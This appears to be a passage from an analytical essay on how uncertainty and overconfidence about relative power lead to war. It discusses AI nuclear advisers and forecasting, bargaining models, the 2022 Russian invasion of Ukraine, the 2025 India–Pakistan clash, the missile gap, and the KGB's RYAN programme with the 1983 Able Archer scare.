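Two governments may also build AI advisers that interpret the same event differently. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that this is likely because nuclear powers disagree about what deterrence is. The English word suggests a threat to respond if attacked. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and can include acting first to limit what a rival does. The Russian concept covers conventional weapons, diplomacy and information operations as well as nuclear forces.

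A Russian system might therefore recommend moving missiles to restrain NATO and prevent a war, while a Western system built on the English idea of deterrence might classify the same move as preparation for an attack. Both systems would be working as designed, and each government might trust its own because it used familiar concepts.

Some of the confusion is deliberate. A 2024 Russian policy document stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Russian military thinkers also write about "reflexive control", which means shaping the information opponents receive so that their own reasoning leads them to the decision Russia wants. An AI adviser that reads huge amounts of public information could be an attractive target for this. It would also learn from an incomplete record of nuclear near misses, because governments have probably kept many of them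 secret.

Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues gives her argument only mixed support. Chinese companies built the two models that chose nuclear options most often and also the one that chose them least, so the country where a model was built did not predict its advice. The models did take national doctrine into account. When advising China, for example, they mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first in 25% of the responses that the researchers examined closely. On average, they recommended nuclear options to North Korea in 31% of responses and to the United States in 10%. This gap may reflect real differences in strategy or assumptions picked up in training.

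These were commercial models answering in English. A system trained on a general staff's secret plans might follow that staff's doctrine much more closely. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two governments could therefore get different advice from the same model if each consulted it in its own language.

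### Accurate systems with different secrets

Under Kreps's proposal, countries agree on common methods while each keeps its secrets. But two governments can use the same excellent forecasting system and still reach conflicting estimates if they give it different information. Forecasting companies already compete on the information they give their systems. Mantic, for example, gives its AI paywalled data that ordinary models can't easily reach. A government can go much further by adding its own war plans, weapons tests and intelligence reports.

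Suppose A's chance of winning a war against B depends on two facts. Only A knows whether its new drones work, and only B knows whether it has a hidden reserve of missiles. An outsider thinks the drones are as likely to work as to fail, and that B is as likely to have the reserve as not. A's chance is 0.9 if the drones work and there is no reserve, 0.1 if the drones fail and there is a reserve, and 0.5 otherwise. In fact the drones work and B has the reserve, so A's true chance is 0.5.

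A's system has data on the drones but not the reserve, so it averages 0.9 and 0.5 and puts A's chance of winning at 0.7. B's system has data on the reserve but not the drones, so it averages 0.5 and 0.1 and puts A's chance at 0.3. Both forecasts are as accurate as the systems' information allows, since A would win 70% of the wars in which its system gave that forecast. But if each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, A will insist on at least 0.6 of the prize and B will concede no more than 0.4.

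Better AI could even create this disagreement. If neither side's analysts had been able to tell how their own secret affected the odds, both sides would have put A's chance of winning at 0.5 and could have reached a deal.

AI is more likely to help if it uncovers what the rival is hiding. If each side's system could also detect the other's secret with 90% accuracy, A's estimate would fall to 0.54 and B's would rise to 0.46, close enough for a deal. If only A's system could do this, B's estimate would stay at 0.3, still too far from A's 0.54. A country that gained a large lead in intelligence would understand the balance of power better but might still face a rival that did not.

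The two governments could instead exchange forecasts. If A learned that B's system really put its chance at 0.3, it could work out that B had the reserve and lower its own estimate to 0.5. But A would have to trust B's report, and B would want A to believe that the forecast was 0.3 even if it had no reserve. A would also have to trust the quality of B's system, which may be secret. A founder of a forecasting company told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems than the public ones.

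## Whether wars follow from disagreement about power

Testing Blainey's claim directly requires knowing how likely each government thought it was to win, both before wars and before crises that ended peacefully. Governments rarely put such estimates into numbers and usually keep them secret, so scholars have relied mostly on substitutes, such as public statistics on soldiers and steel, secret treaties that later came to light, and the judgments of people in experiments.

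### Measuring power from public statistics

Most statistical research on war uses an index from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic database. The index averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. To compare two states, researchers divide one state's index by the sum of both. If A averages 9% of the world totals and B averages 3%, A's capability ratio is 0.75. The calculation does not estimate A's chance of winning a war, though the ratio is easily mistaken for that probability.

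Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale wars, and found it barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to combine the same underlying data into a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicted outcomes about ten times better. The data evidently contained useful information about who would win, most of which the standard ratio lost.

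A poor measure of power can hide a cause of war. Suppose half of all pairs of rivals are evenly matched and have a 20% risk of conflict, while the other pairs have a 10% risk. If an index misclassifies 40% of each group, the measured risk will be 16% for the pairs it labels evenly matched and 14% for the rest. A researcher might conclude that the balance of power hardly matters, even though being evenly matched doubles the risk.

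Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study using their score and, unlike the original study, found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangements was much stronger than the other. In 18 other studies that accounted for relative power, their score usually fitted the data better than the standard ratio.

The result on benefits counts against the view that relative power affects only the terms of a settlement, not the probability of war. It does not show why bargaining fails in these cases. The weaker state may not know how much it must concede, or it may fear that any concession will invite further demands.

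### Are equal rivals more likely to fight?

If uncertainty causes wars, they should be more common where power is hardest to judge. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argued that power is hardest to judge when two states are about equally strong. His model and data indicated that private information matters most near equality, which makes disputes more likely.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose A's chance of winning equals its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides, and A knows only that B's strength is either 8 or 12. If A's strength is 10, its chance of winning is 0.56 against the weaker B and 0.45 against the stronger. If A's strength is 100, its chances are 0.93 and 0.89. A knows equally little about B's strength in both cases, but the gap between its possible chances of winning is about three times as large when the two sides are evenly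 matched.

This makes a gamble more attractive. If war costs each side 0.1, Slantchev and Tarar's rule implies that the evenly matched A will risk war if it thinks the probability that B is strong is below about 34%, while the much stronger A will do so only if it thinks that probability is below about 14%.

Later research casts doubt on the link between equality and war. *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) points out that the difference in power between neighbouring states changes little over time, so it mostly reflects the conditions in which they became states. Those conditions may also cause disputes. For example, two countries that emerge from the same collapsing empire may be about equally strong and disagree about their new border. The statistical relationship between equality and the outbreak of disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared when the analysis controlled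 for any one of several measures of these conditions. There was no relationship at all between equality and full-scale wars in the same period.

This removes one of the main statistical patterns that seemed to support the idea that uncertainty causes wars, but it does not refute the idea. More than twenty years after Reed's article, *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) found no consensus on whether disputes are more likely between equal or unequal rivals. It argues that researchers have generally overlooked the loss-of-strength gradient, the idea that a state's power declines with distance from home. Two countries with very different overall strength may be evenly matched on a remote border, where the stronger one can use only a small part of its army.

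### Secret alliances

*Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (Bas and Schub, 2016) uses secret alliances as a more direct source of private information. A state with a secret ally knows it is stronger than its rival thinks. Historians have since learned of many such alliances from archives and published treaties, so researchers can identify pairs of states in which one or both had a hidden reason for confidence.

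Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a war without allies. If each has secretly found an ally that would raise its chance to 0.6 against an opponent fighting alone, their estimates of their own chances will add up to 1.2. No deal will satisfy both unless their combined losses from fighting would be at least 0.2 of what is at stake. If both allies join the war, each side's chance of winning will still be 0.5.

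Bas and Schub found that conflict was more likely when secret alliances gave rivals grounds for this kind of optimism. Their test is closer to Blainey's theory than a study of equal and unequal rivals is, because it uses something that one government knew and the other probably did not. But governments do not sign secret alliances at random. A state that already expects a war has more reason to look for an ally, so the alliance may be a sign that war is coming rather than a cause of it. Spies may also have told the rival about the alliance, in which case there was no disagreement.

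The result is compatible with Fey and Ramsay's conclusion that mutual optimism is "at best a partial explanation for war", because optimism can make war more likely even if some optimistic rivals settle and some pessimistic ones fight.

### Crises that did not lead to war

Historians can often find overconfidence in the letters and minutes of governments that went to war. To know whether it made war more likely, they would also have to look for it in crises that ended peacefully, which attract much less research.

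Suppose there have been 100 serious crises, of which 20 led to war, and that both sides expected to win in 15 of those 20. Whether this is evidence that mutual optimism leads to war depends on how often both sides expected to win in the other 80 crises.

| Peaceful crises in which both sides expected to win | Risk of war when both expected to win | Risk of war otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 80 | 15 of 35 (43%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
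| 60 of 80 | 15 of 75 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

Optimism on both sides makes war more than five times as likely in the first case but makes no difference in the second. A historian who studied only the 20 wars would find the same 15 examples of mutual optimism in both cases.

Knowing how a war ended also distorts judgments of the people who started it. A government that correctly puts its chance of winning at 70% will still lose three wars in ten, and its confidence will look foolish after each defeat. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) explains that the usual way to test such estimates is to collect many 70% predictions and see whether about 70% come true. Wars and battles are too rare for this, and people may disagree about whether a war was a success even after it ends. Researchers have therefore tested the same habits of judgment on questions they can score.

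### Overconfidence in experiments

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues had about 200 volunteers play the leaders of invented countries disputing a valuable resource. Before the game, players estimated how well they would do compared with the others. On average they overestimated, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Players with more testosterone had higher expectations, but this was not true among men alone or women alone, so the hormone may not have been the cause.

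The experiment links overconfidence to attacks, which historical statistics can hardly do. But it does not prove that overconfidence caused the attacks, because aggressive people may also tend to be confident. The volunteers risked nothing comparable to a war, and most had no experience of government.

Friedman studied people who do have this experience. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries took his surveys at four military colleges in North America and Europe. About three quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. Each official judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. One statement was about whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were about future events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the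 end of 2022.

Overconfidence here means being too certain of a judgment, whereas Johnson and colleagues measured how much people overrated their own performance. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online did about as well as the officials. Volunteers in an earlier forecasting project did much better. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials.

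Friedman measured overall accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each estimate and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. If they had made every judgment less certain, 96% of them would have improved their scores.

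These results cast doubt on Fey and Ramsay's assumption that confident states are usually right. In the earlier example, A could safely demand half of the prize or gamble by demanding 0.8, which only a weak B would accept. The table compares the risk of war from that gamble if A's beliefs are right on average with the risk if A is only as accurate as Friedman's officials.

| A's stated confidence that B is weak | Risk of war if A's beliefs are right on average | Risk of war if A is as accurate as the officials |
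|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 45% |
| 90% | 10% | 43% |
| 95% | 5% | 38% |

In the last column, the risk of war barely falls as A becomes more confident. When A is 90% sure, it expects an average payoff of 0.75 from the larger demand but gets about 0.59. This is still more than the 0.5 it could have had safely, so a well-informed A would also have gambled, but it would have known that the risk was four times as high as the overconfident A believed. The comparison assumes that officials judge a rival's strength about as accurately as they answered the survey.

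The officials also tended to overestimate the chances that whatever statement they were asked about was true. In one experiment, Friedman asked some of them for the chances that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Both cannot be true, so the average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110% on average. This may be because people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false.

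A similar bias could contribute to mutual optimism if each government asks its own staff how likely their country is to win. If the estimates in two evenly matched countries added up to 110%, and the combined losses from war were below 10% of the prize's value, no deal would be acceptable to both.

Official procedures may correct some of these errors. Friedman notes that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were generally too cautious. American intelligence estimates on the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but later improved. Leaders do not always use such careful work, however. George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on an intuitive belief that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

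Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading a warning that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who had not read it, almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. They would still have done better by answering 50% to every question, and the study could not show whether the improvement lasted.

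### What each side expected in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a good case for comparing explanations because much evidence about expectations became public soon afterwards. On 8 March 2022, the CIA director, William Burns, told a congressional committee that President Putin had attacked on the basis of four assumptions: that Ukraine was weak and easily intimidated, that European leaders were distracted and would avoid risks, that Russia's economy could withstand sanctions, and that its modernised army would win quickly and with little loss. Burns was describing an opponent's thinking from the outside, but Russia's plans support his account.

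In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a 2022 study for the British defence research institute RUSI, Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues concluded that Russia meant to complete the invasion in ten days and annex the country by August. Moscow kept the plan so secret that many units received their orders only hours before they crossed the border. Few had prepared for a long fight, and columns advancing on Kyiv soon ran short of supplies. This planning suggests that the Russian government did not expect serious resistance.

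The Ukrainian government doubted until very late that a full-scale invasion was coming. In January 2022 its defence minister said publicly that Russia had not yet assembled the strike force it would need. Ukraine had many of its best troops in the east, where it had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, and Russian troops north of Kyiv at first outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. Ukrainian leaders misjudged what Russia was about to do, but they judged their country's ability to resist much more accurately than Russia's leaders did.

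American officials made roughly the opposite mistakes. U.S. intelligence agencies discovered the invasion plan months in advance, and the United States warned the world. But American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and the United States offered to help President Zelensky leave the capital. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March 2022 that he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight because he thought the country was less ready than it should have been. He called this a bad assessment. In Afghanistan the year before, by contrast, the United States had expected its allies to hold out much longer than they did.

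The factors that mattered most were therefore hard to count. Russia's defence budget was about ten times Ukraine's, but nobody could tell from the budgets that Zelensky would stay in Kyiv, that many civilians would volunteer, or that Russian commanders would struggle to supply their columns. Some misjudged factors were easier to observe. Outsiders could have counted Ukraine's artillery, which was large by European standards. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that Ukraine stopped the advance on Kyiv mainly with massed artillery, although public accounts gave much of the credit to Western anti-tank missiles.

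### Why Russia attacked

Overconfidence explains the timing and form of the Russian attack better than any other single cause. If Putin had expected years of fighting and several hundred thousand Russian casualties, he might still have used force against Ukraine, but he would have had little reason to choose the plan he did. This partly fits Blainey's theory. Moscow overrated its chances, and Kyiv, which rated Ukraine's chances higher than Moscow did, refused to become a Russian dependency. But Washington largely shared Moscow's view of who would win. This agreement between the two nuclear powers did not prevent the war, and it probably made Western threats to arm Ukraine less frightening.

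Fear of a future shift in power also played some part, at least in Putin's stated reasons. In his speech on 24 February, he called Ukraine's growing military ties with NATO an intolerable threat and compared waiting to the Soviet Union's failed attempts to avoid provoking Germany before 1941. Ukraine's army had in fact improved greatly since 2014, with Western training and weapons. But NATO had set no date for Ukraine to join, and its members were deeply divided over membership. If Russia had feared only Ukrainian membership, it could have kept up the pressure without invading.

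The two explanations can reinforce each other. In Powell's model, a declining state attacks when the coming shift in power is large compared with the destruction a war would cause. If Russian leaders thought a war would destroy only 5% of what was at stake, a drop of just over 0.05 in their chance of winning would have been enough reason to attack. If they had expected it to destroy 40%, the drop would have had to be greater than 0.67. A government that underestimates how destructive a war would be can therefore decide to attack over a slow decline it would otherwise have tolerated.

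Putin's aims made a settlement so hard to reach. In a July 2021 essay, he argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. A leader who values controlling a country very highly will accept heavy losses to get it, and may prefer war to any terms that leave it independent. The bargaining model can include such a leader, since losses from war are measured relative to the value of the prize, but it doesn't explain why the leader values the prize so highly.

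Events after March 2022 are further evidence that disagreement about power does not fully explain the war. By the end of that month, Russia knew that it could not take Kyiv quickly, and withdrew from the area. If false expectations had been the only obstacle, a settlement should then have been much easier. The two sides did negotiate in Istanbul, but one of the hardest issues was who would defend Ukraine if Russia attacked again. This was a commitment problem, which better intelligence could not have solved. In September 2022, Russia called up 300,000 reservists and claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, including land it did not control.

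Fighting also did not steadily improve everyone's estimates. After Ukraine's successes in 2022, many Western supporters expected its summer 2023 offensive to break through to the Sea of Azov. Russian minefields and fortifications stopped it far short of the coast. Those who had underestimated Ukraine in the first year now underestimated how well Russia could defend, partly because their lessons came from a different kind of battle.

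### What India and Pakistan learned in May 2025

In many bargaining models, battles bring the two sides' estimates of their relative power closer together until they can settle. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a hard test of this idea because it lasted only four days and both countries had nuclear weapons.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft in a large air battle. Drone and missile attacks followed. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases and Pakistan fired at Indian military targets. The two sides then agreed to a ceasefire that day.

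Combat did correct some technical estimates. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Indian pilots had believed they were out of reach of Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missiles, because Indian intelligence put their range at about 150 kilometres. Pakistan shot down a French-built Rafale fighter with a missile fired from about 200 kilometres away. At the end of May 2025, India's top military officer, General Anil Chauhan, acknowledged that India had lost aircraft, without saying how many. He said India had found and corrected its tactical mistakes within two days and then flown again, striking from long range.

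But the two governments disagreed even about how many aircraft each had lost. Pakistan first claimed to have shot down five Indian jets and later six, a figure Chauhan rejected. In August the head of the Indian air force said India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and a large surveillance aircraft. Pakistan denied losing any of them, and its defence minister suggested that both countries open their aircraft inventories to independent inspection.

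They also drew different conclusions from events that neither disputed. Indian leaders emphasised the strikes on Pakistani air bases, which suggested that India could hit targets deep inside Pakistan without starting a nuclear war. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would answer future terrorist attacks in the same way and would not give in to nuclear blackmail. Pakistani leaders emphasised the air battle of 7 May, in which their pilots shot down some of India's best aircraft. Two weeks later, Pakistan's government promoted the army chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal.

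Fighting can push two sides' estimates of their relative power apart when each side wins something. Suppose India and Pakistan initially agree that each is equally likely to have the stronger forces, and that the stronger side wins any one exchange three times in four. If each then wins one exchange, the evidence cancels out, and both should still put the probability that India is stronger at 0.5. But if each government counts its own victory and dismisses its defeat as bad luck or an error it has since corrected, India will put that probability at 0.75 and Pakistan will put it at 0.25.

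Some of the difference may have been for show, since both governments had domestic audiences that wanted a victory and reason to look confident before the next crisis. Their military decisions are probably better evidence of what they believed. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional rockets and missiles, the kind of weapon India had used to strike its air bases. Its generals had apparently taken those strikes more seriously than their public statements suggested. India's air force changed tactics during the fighting, which shows that it took its early losses seriously too.

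An earlier clash had also failed to settle who was stronger. In February 2019 India bombed a site near Balakot in Pakistan, and the next day Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, which Pakistan denied. Both governments claimed success, and six years later they fought again on a larger scale. This fits Smith and Stam's finding that short wars do less than long ones to prevent later violence. But it does not prove that disagreement about power caused the second clash, since India's immediate motive was to punish the attack on the tourists, and it may have struck mainly because it trusted both sides to keep the fighting limited.

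## Whether false beliefs about the nuclear balance cause crises

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability in the AI race depends less on how fast the technology advances than on what leaders believe and expect about it. He divides the path to war into two steps. First, something gives leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity, hubris or confusion. Then deterrence fails because they decide that force is a good idea despite the risks. A false belief may give leaders a motive for war without causing deterrence to fail.

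Historians have studied two Cold War cases closely. From 1957 to 1961, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in long-range missiles. In the early 1980s, some Soviet leaders and intelligence officers feared that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack, which it was not planning to do. Neither belief led to war, but historians still disagree about how dangerous each one was.

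### The missile gap

American overestimates of Soviet nuclear strength began before the missile age. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* quotes a 1950 judgment that Moscow had 25 atomic bombs available to use against the United States, but the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts then had to forecast how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. They had little evidence of how many its government had ordered, so they relied heavily on how many its factories could produce.

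| When American agencies made the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in autumn 1961 | About 4 operational launch pads |

The Soviet Union could probably have built more long-range missiles, but its first one was huge and expensive, took hours to prepare, and needed a launch site that was easy to see. Moscow decided to wait for a better design and meanwhile built many shorter-range missiles that could hit Western Europe.

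Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the American mistake. He boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and in 1959 he claimed that a single factory had made 250 of them in a year. He could have said this whether or not it was true, so Fearon's model implies that a rival should ignore it. But Sputnik had already proved that the Soviet rocket worked, and Americans could not easily check how many the Soviets had.

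President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had flown over parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding missile bases on the predicted scale. But the flights left large areas unseen, and he did not want to reveal that they were taking place. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. When his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, the White House disowned the remark.

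Satellites settled the question. In August 1960 the first successful mission of Corona, a secret American satellite programme, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the likely deployment areas to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

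By then the false belief had helped justify a large American build-up. After Sputnik the United States arranged to place 60 medium-range missiles in Britain, 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey, and put a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert. Kennedy sped up the Polaris and Minuteman programmes in early 1961, before the new estimate. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles. Fear of a gap cannot explain all of this, because Kennedy continued the build-up after learning the truth. But McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union planned to build.

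### Berlin and Cuba

Historians disagree about whether the missile gap also caused crises. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months. In a 1966 book, the RAND analysts Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush argued that he was exaggerating Soviet missile strength to win concessions there. Some historians think the causes lay mainly in Germany. Marc Trachtenberg emphasises Soviet fears that West Germany would obtain nuclear weapons, and Hope Harrison emphasises pressure from East Germany, which was losing people through Berlin. These causes would have existed without any missile gap, though the apparent Soviet lead may have made Khrushchev bolder.

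The end of the crisis does not show that the bluff was driving it either. Khrushchev withdrew his latest deadline on 17 October 1961, four days before Gilpatric announced American superiority. Six days after that announcement, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin checkpoint.

AI Frontiers states that the mythical bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s contributed to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The connection is plausible but indirect, since American leaders had learned a year before the crisis that the missile gap was false. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet missile strength, and the United States had far more intercontinental missiles. He had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. He resented the American missiles in Turkey, which Washington had offered to its allies after Sputnik. But he also wanted to protect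 Cuba from an American invasion, and historians disagree about which motive was stronger.

If the indirect connection is right, the crisis happened partly because Americans corrected a false belief about the nuclear balance. Khrushchev lost an advantage that had depended on their mistake, and he tried to replace it with real missiles.

### A computer score for Soviet weakness

The Soviet fears of the early 1980s concerned American intentions as well as American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed these fears for the White House in a 1990 report, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, which drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The report describes an intelligence programme called RYAN, an acronym of the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

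According to the board, the KGB developed a computer model in the 1970s to measure the balance of power between the two countries. The model used about 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, reportedly received monthly results.

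The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60 but preferred 70 for extra margin. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board also repeated a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of crossing that threshold, but it found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score.

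The score was a bad guide to whether the Soviet Union could deter an attack, because a shortage of labour or foreign currency would not stop surviving missiles from retaliating. The board estimated that the model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required, but that is still about 1,500 warheads.

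Some Soviet worries about vulnerability were well founded. None of the long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off, and normally only 15% to 18% of the missile submarines were on patrol or on their way to patrol areas. Moscow had also learned from an American spy ring how well the US Navy could track those submarines. Other worries rested on errors. Soviet planners feared that Pershing II missiles in West Germany would reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

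The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because it appeared scientific and almost all of them had trained as engineers, but could not determine how much the score influenced them. Leaders may trust AI advisers in a similar way.

### Orders that rewarded alarm

RYAN also used spies to look for signs of a coming attack. In February 1983 KGB headquarters ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. The orders covered military bases and government offices, but also banks, post offices, slaughterhouses, and movements of gold, jewellery and valuable paintings.

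The KGB officers in London who handled political reporting did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they sent what Moscow wanted. When they reported a local appeal for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting, because a government expecting a war might collect blood. In March 1984 they took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority message. The board concluded that the leaders' fears led to more reports, which increased those fears.

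Such a system can produce constant alarm. The Soviet bloc's final list of warning signs, completed in 1986, had 292 entries. Suppose a station checks all of them every two weeks, and each has an independent 1% chance of looking suspicious in normal times. On average, about three will look suspicious at each check, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If an attack were coming and 30% of the signs appeared, the station would see about 88. Headquarters could easily tell the two situations apart if it knew how many signs the station had checked and found normal. But if it receives only a few worrying reports, peace can look like the early stages of an attack.

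The historian Simon Miles doubts that RYAN had much influence in 1983. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses East German, Czechoslovak and other records to argue that it was still a research project. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Officials were still arguing over which signs to include. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

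Some of the disagreement may arise because RYAN combined several activities. The KGB could have had a working model of the overall balance and already been collecting reports while the system meant to combine those reports into a warning was unfinished. Miles gives good reasons to doubt that a computer brought the Soviet Union close to war, but he does not show that the reports had no effect on the people who read them.

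### What happened during Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise tested new communication procedures and simulated the move from normal readiness to full alert. The board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

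Tensions were high in the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Soviet war plans assumed that an attacker might use a large exercise as cover, as the Soviet Union had done before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The Soviet forces responded much more strongly than they had to earlier versions of the exercise. The board reported that they made more than 36 intelligence flights, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and halted other air force flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many planes as possible ready for combat. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response.

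Perroots later became convinced that the danger had been serious. In *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), a letter he wrote as he retired, he called it a "potentially disastrous situation". According to documents released in 2021, the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive attributes this information to signals intelligence. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes Perroots as uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. *Apocalypse Averted* (Kaplan, 2021) argues from the same documents that the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than historians had realised.

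In 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict, and they treated statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board thought this judgment was far too confident. It believed the Soviet fear was real, but said that its depth was hard to gauge and that the United States had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

The board recommended that analysts estimate both how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Suppose analysts thought there was an 80% chance that the Soviet warnings were propaganda and a 20% chance that the fear was real. If ignoring a real fear would do harm worth 100 and taking propaganda seriously would do harm worth 5, the expected harm would be 20 from ignoring the warnings and 4 from taking them seriously. Analysts could therefore recommend caution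 even if they thought the propaganda explanation was four times as likely.

### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was cover for an attack. East German military intelligence described the exercise's scenario accurately in advance and said it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. An officer of the Soviet General Staff said that Soviet listeners monitored the network NATO would have used to order a nuclear strike and expected to recognise a real order.

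The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the Soviet Union shot down the airliner, but there is no record of one about Able Archer. Its next regular meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came to his attention. Miles also points out that much of the story depends on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. Gordievsky recalled a telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives.

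Miles says that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the scenario reached the use of nuclear weapons. Frightened commanders would probably not have relaxed then. But the board found only that the alert was over by 11 November, and it dated the halt in flights to the 10th.

Miles makes a strong case about the political leadership. Most accounts of a near-war rely on Western sources, which are weak evidence of what the Politburo thought. But his evidence also has gaps. Many Russian records are still closed, and retired officials may not want to admit that they panicked. The East German defence minister gave his calm briefing in September, so it isn't evidence of how anyone reacted in November. The documents about the 4th Air Army came out after Miles published his article.

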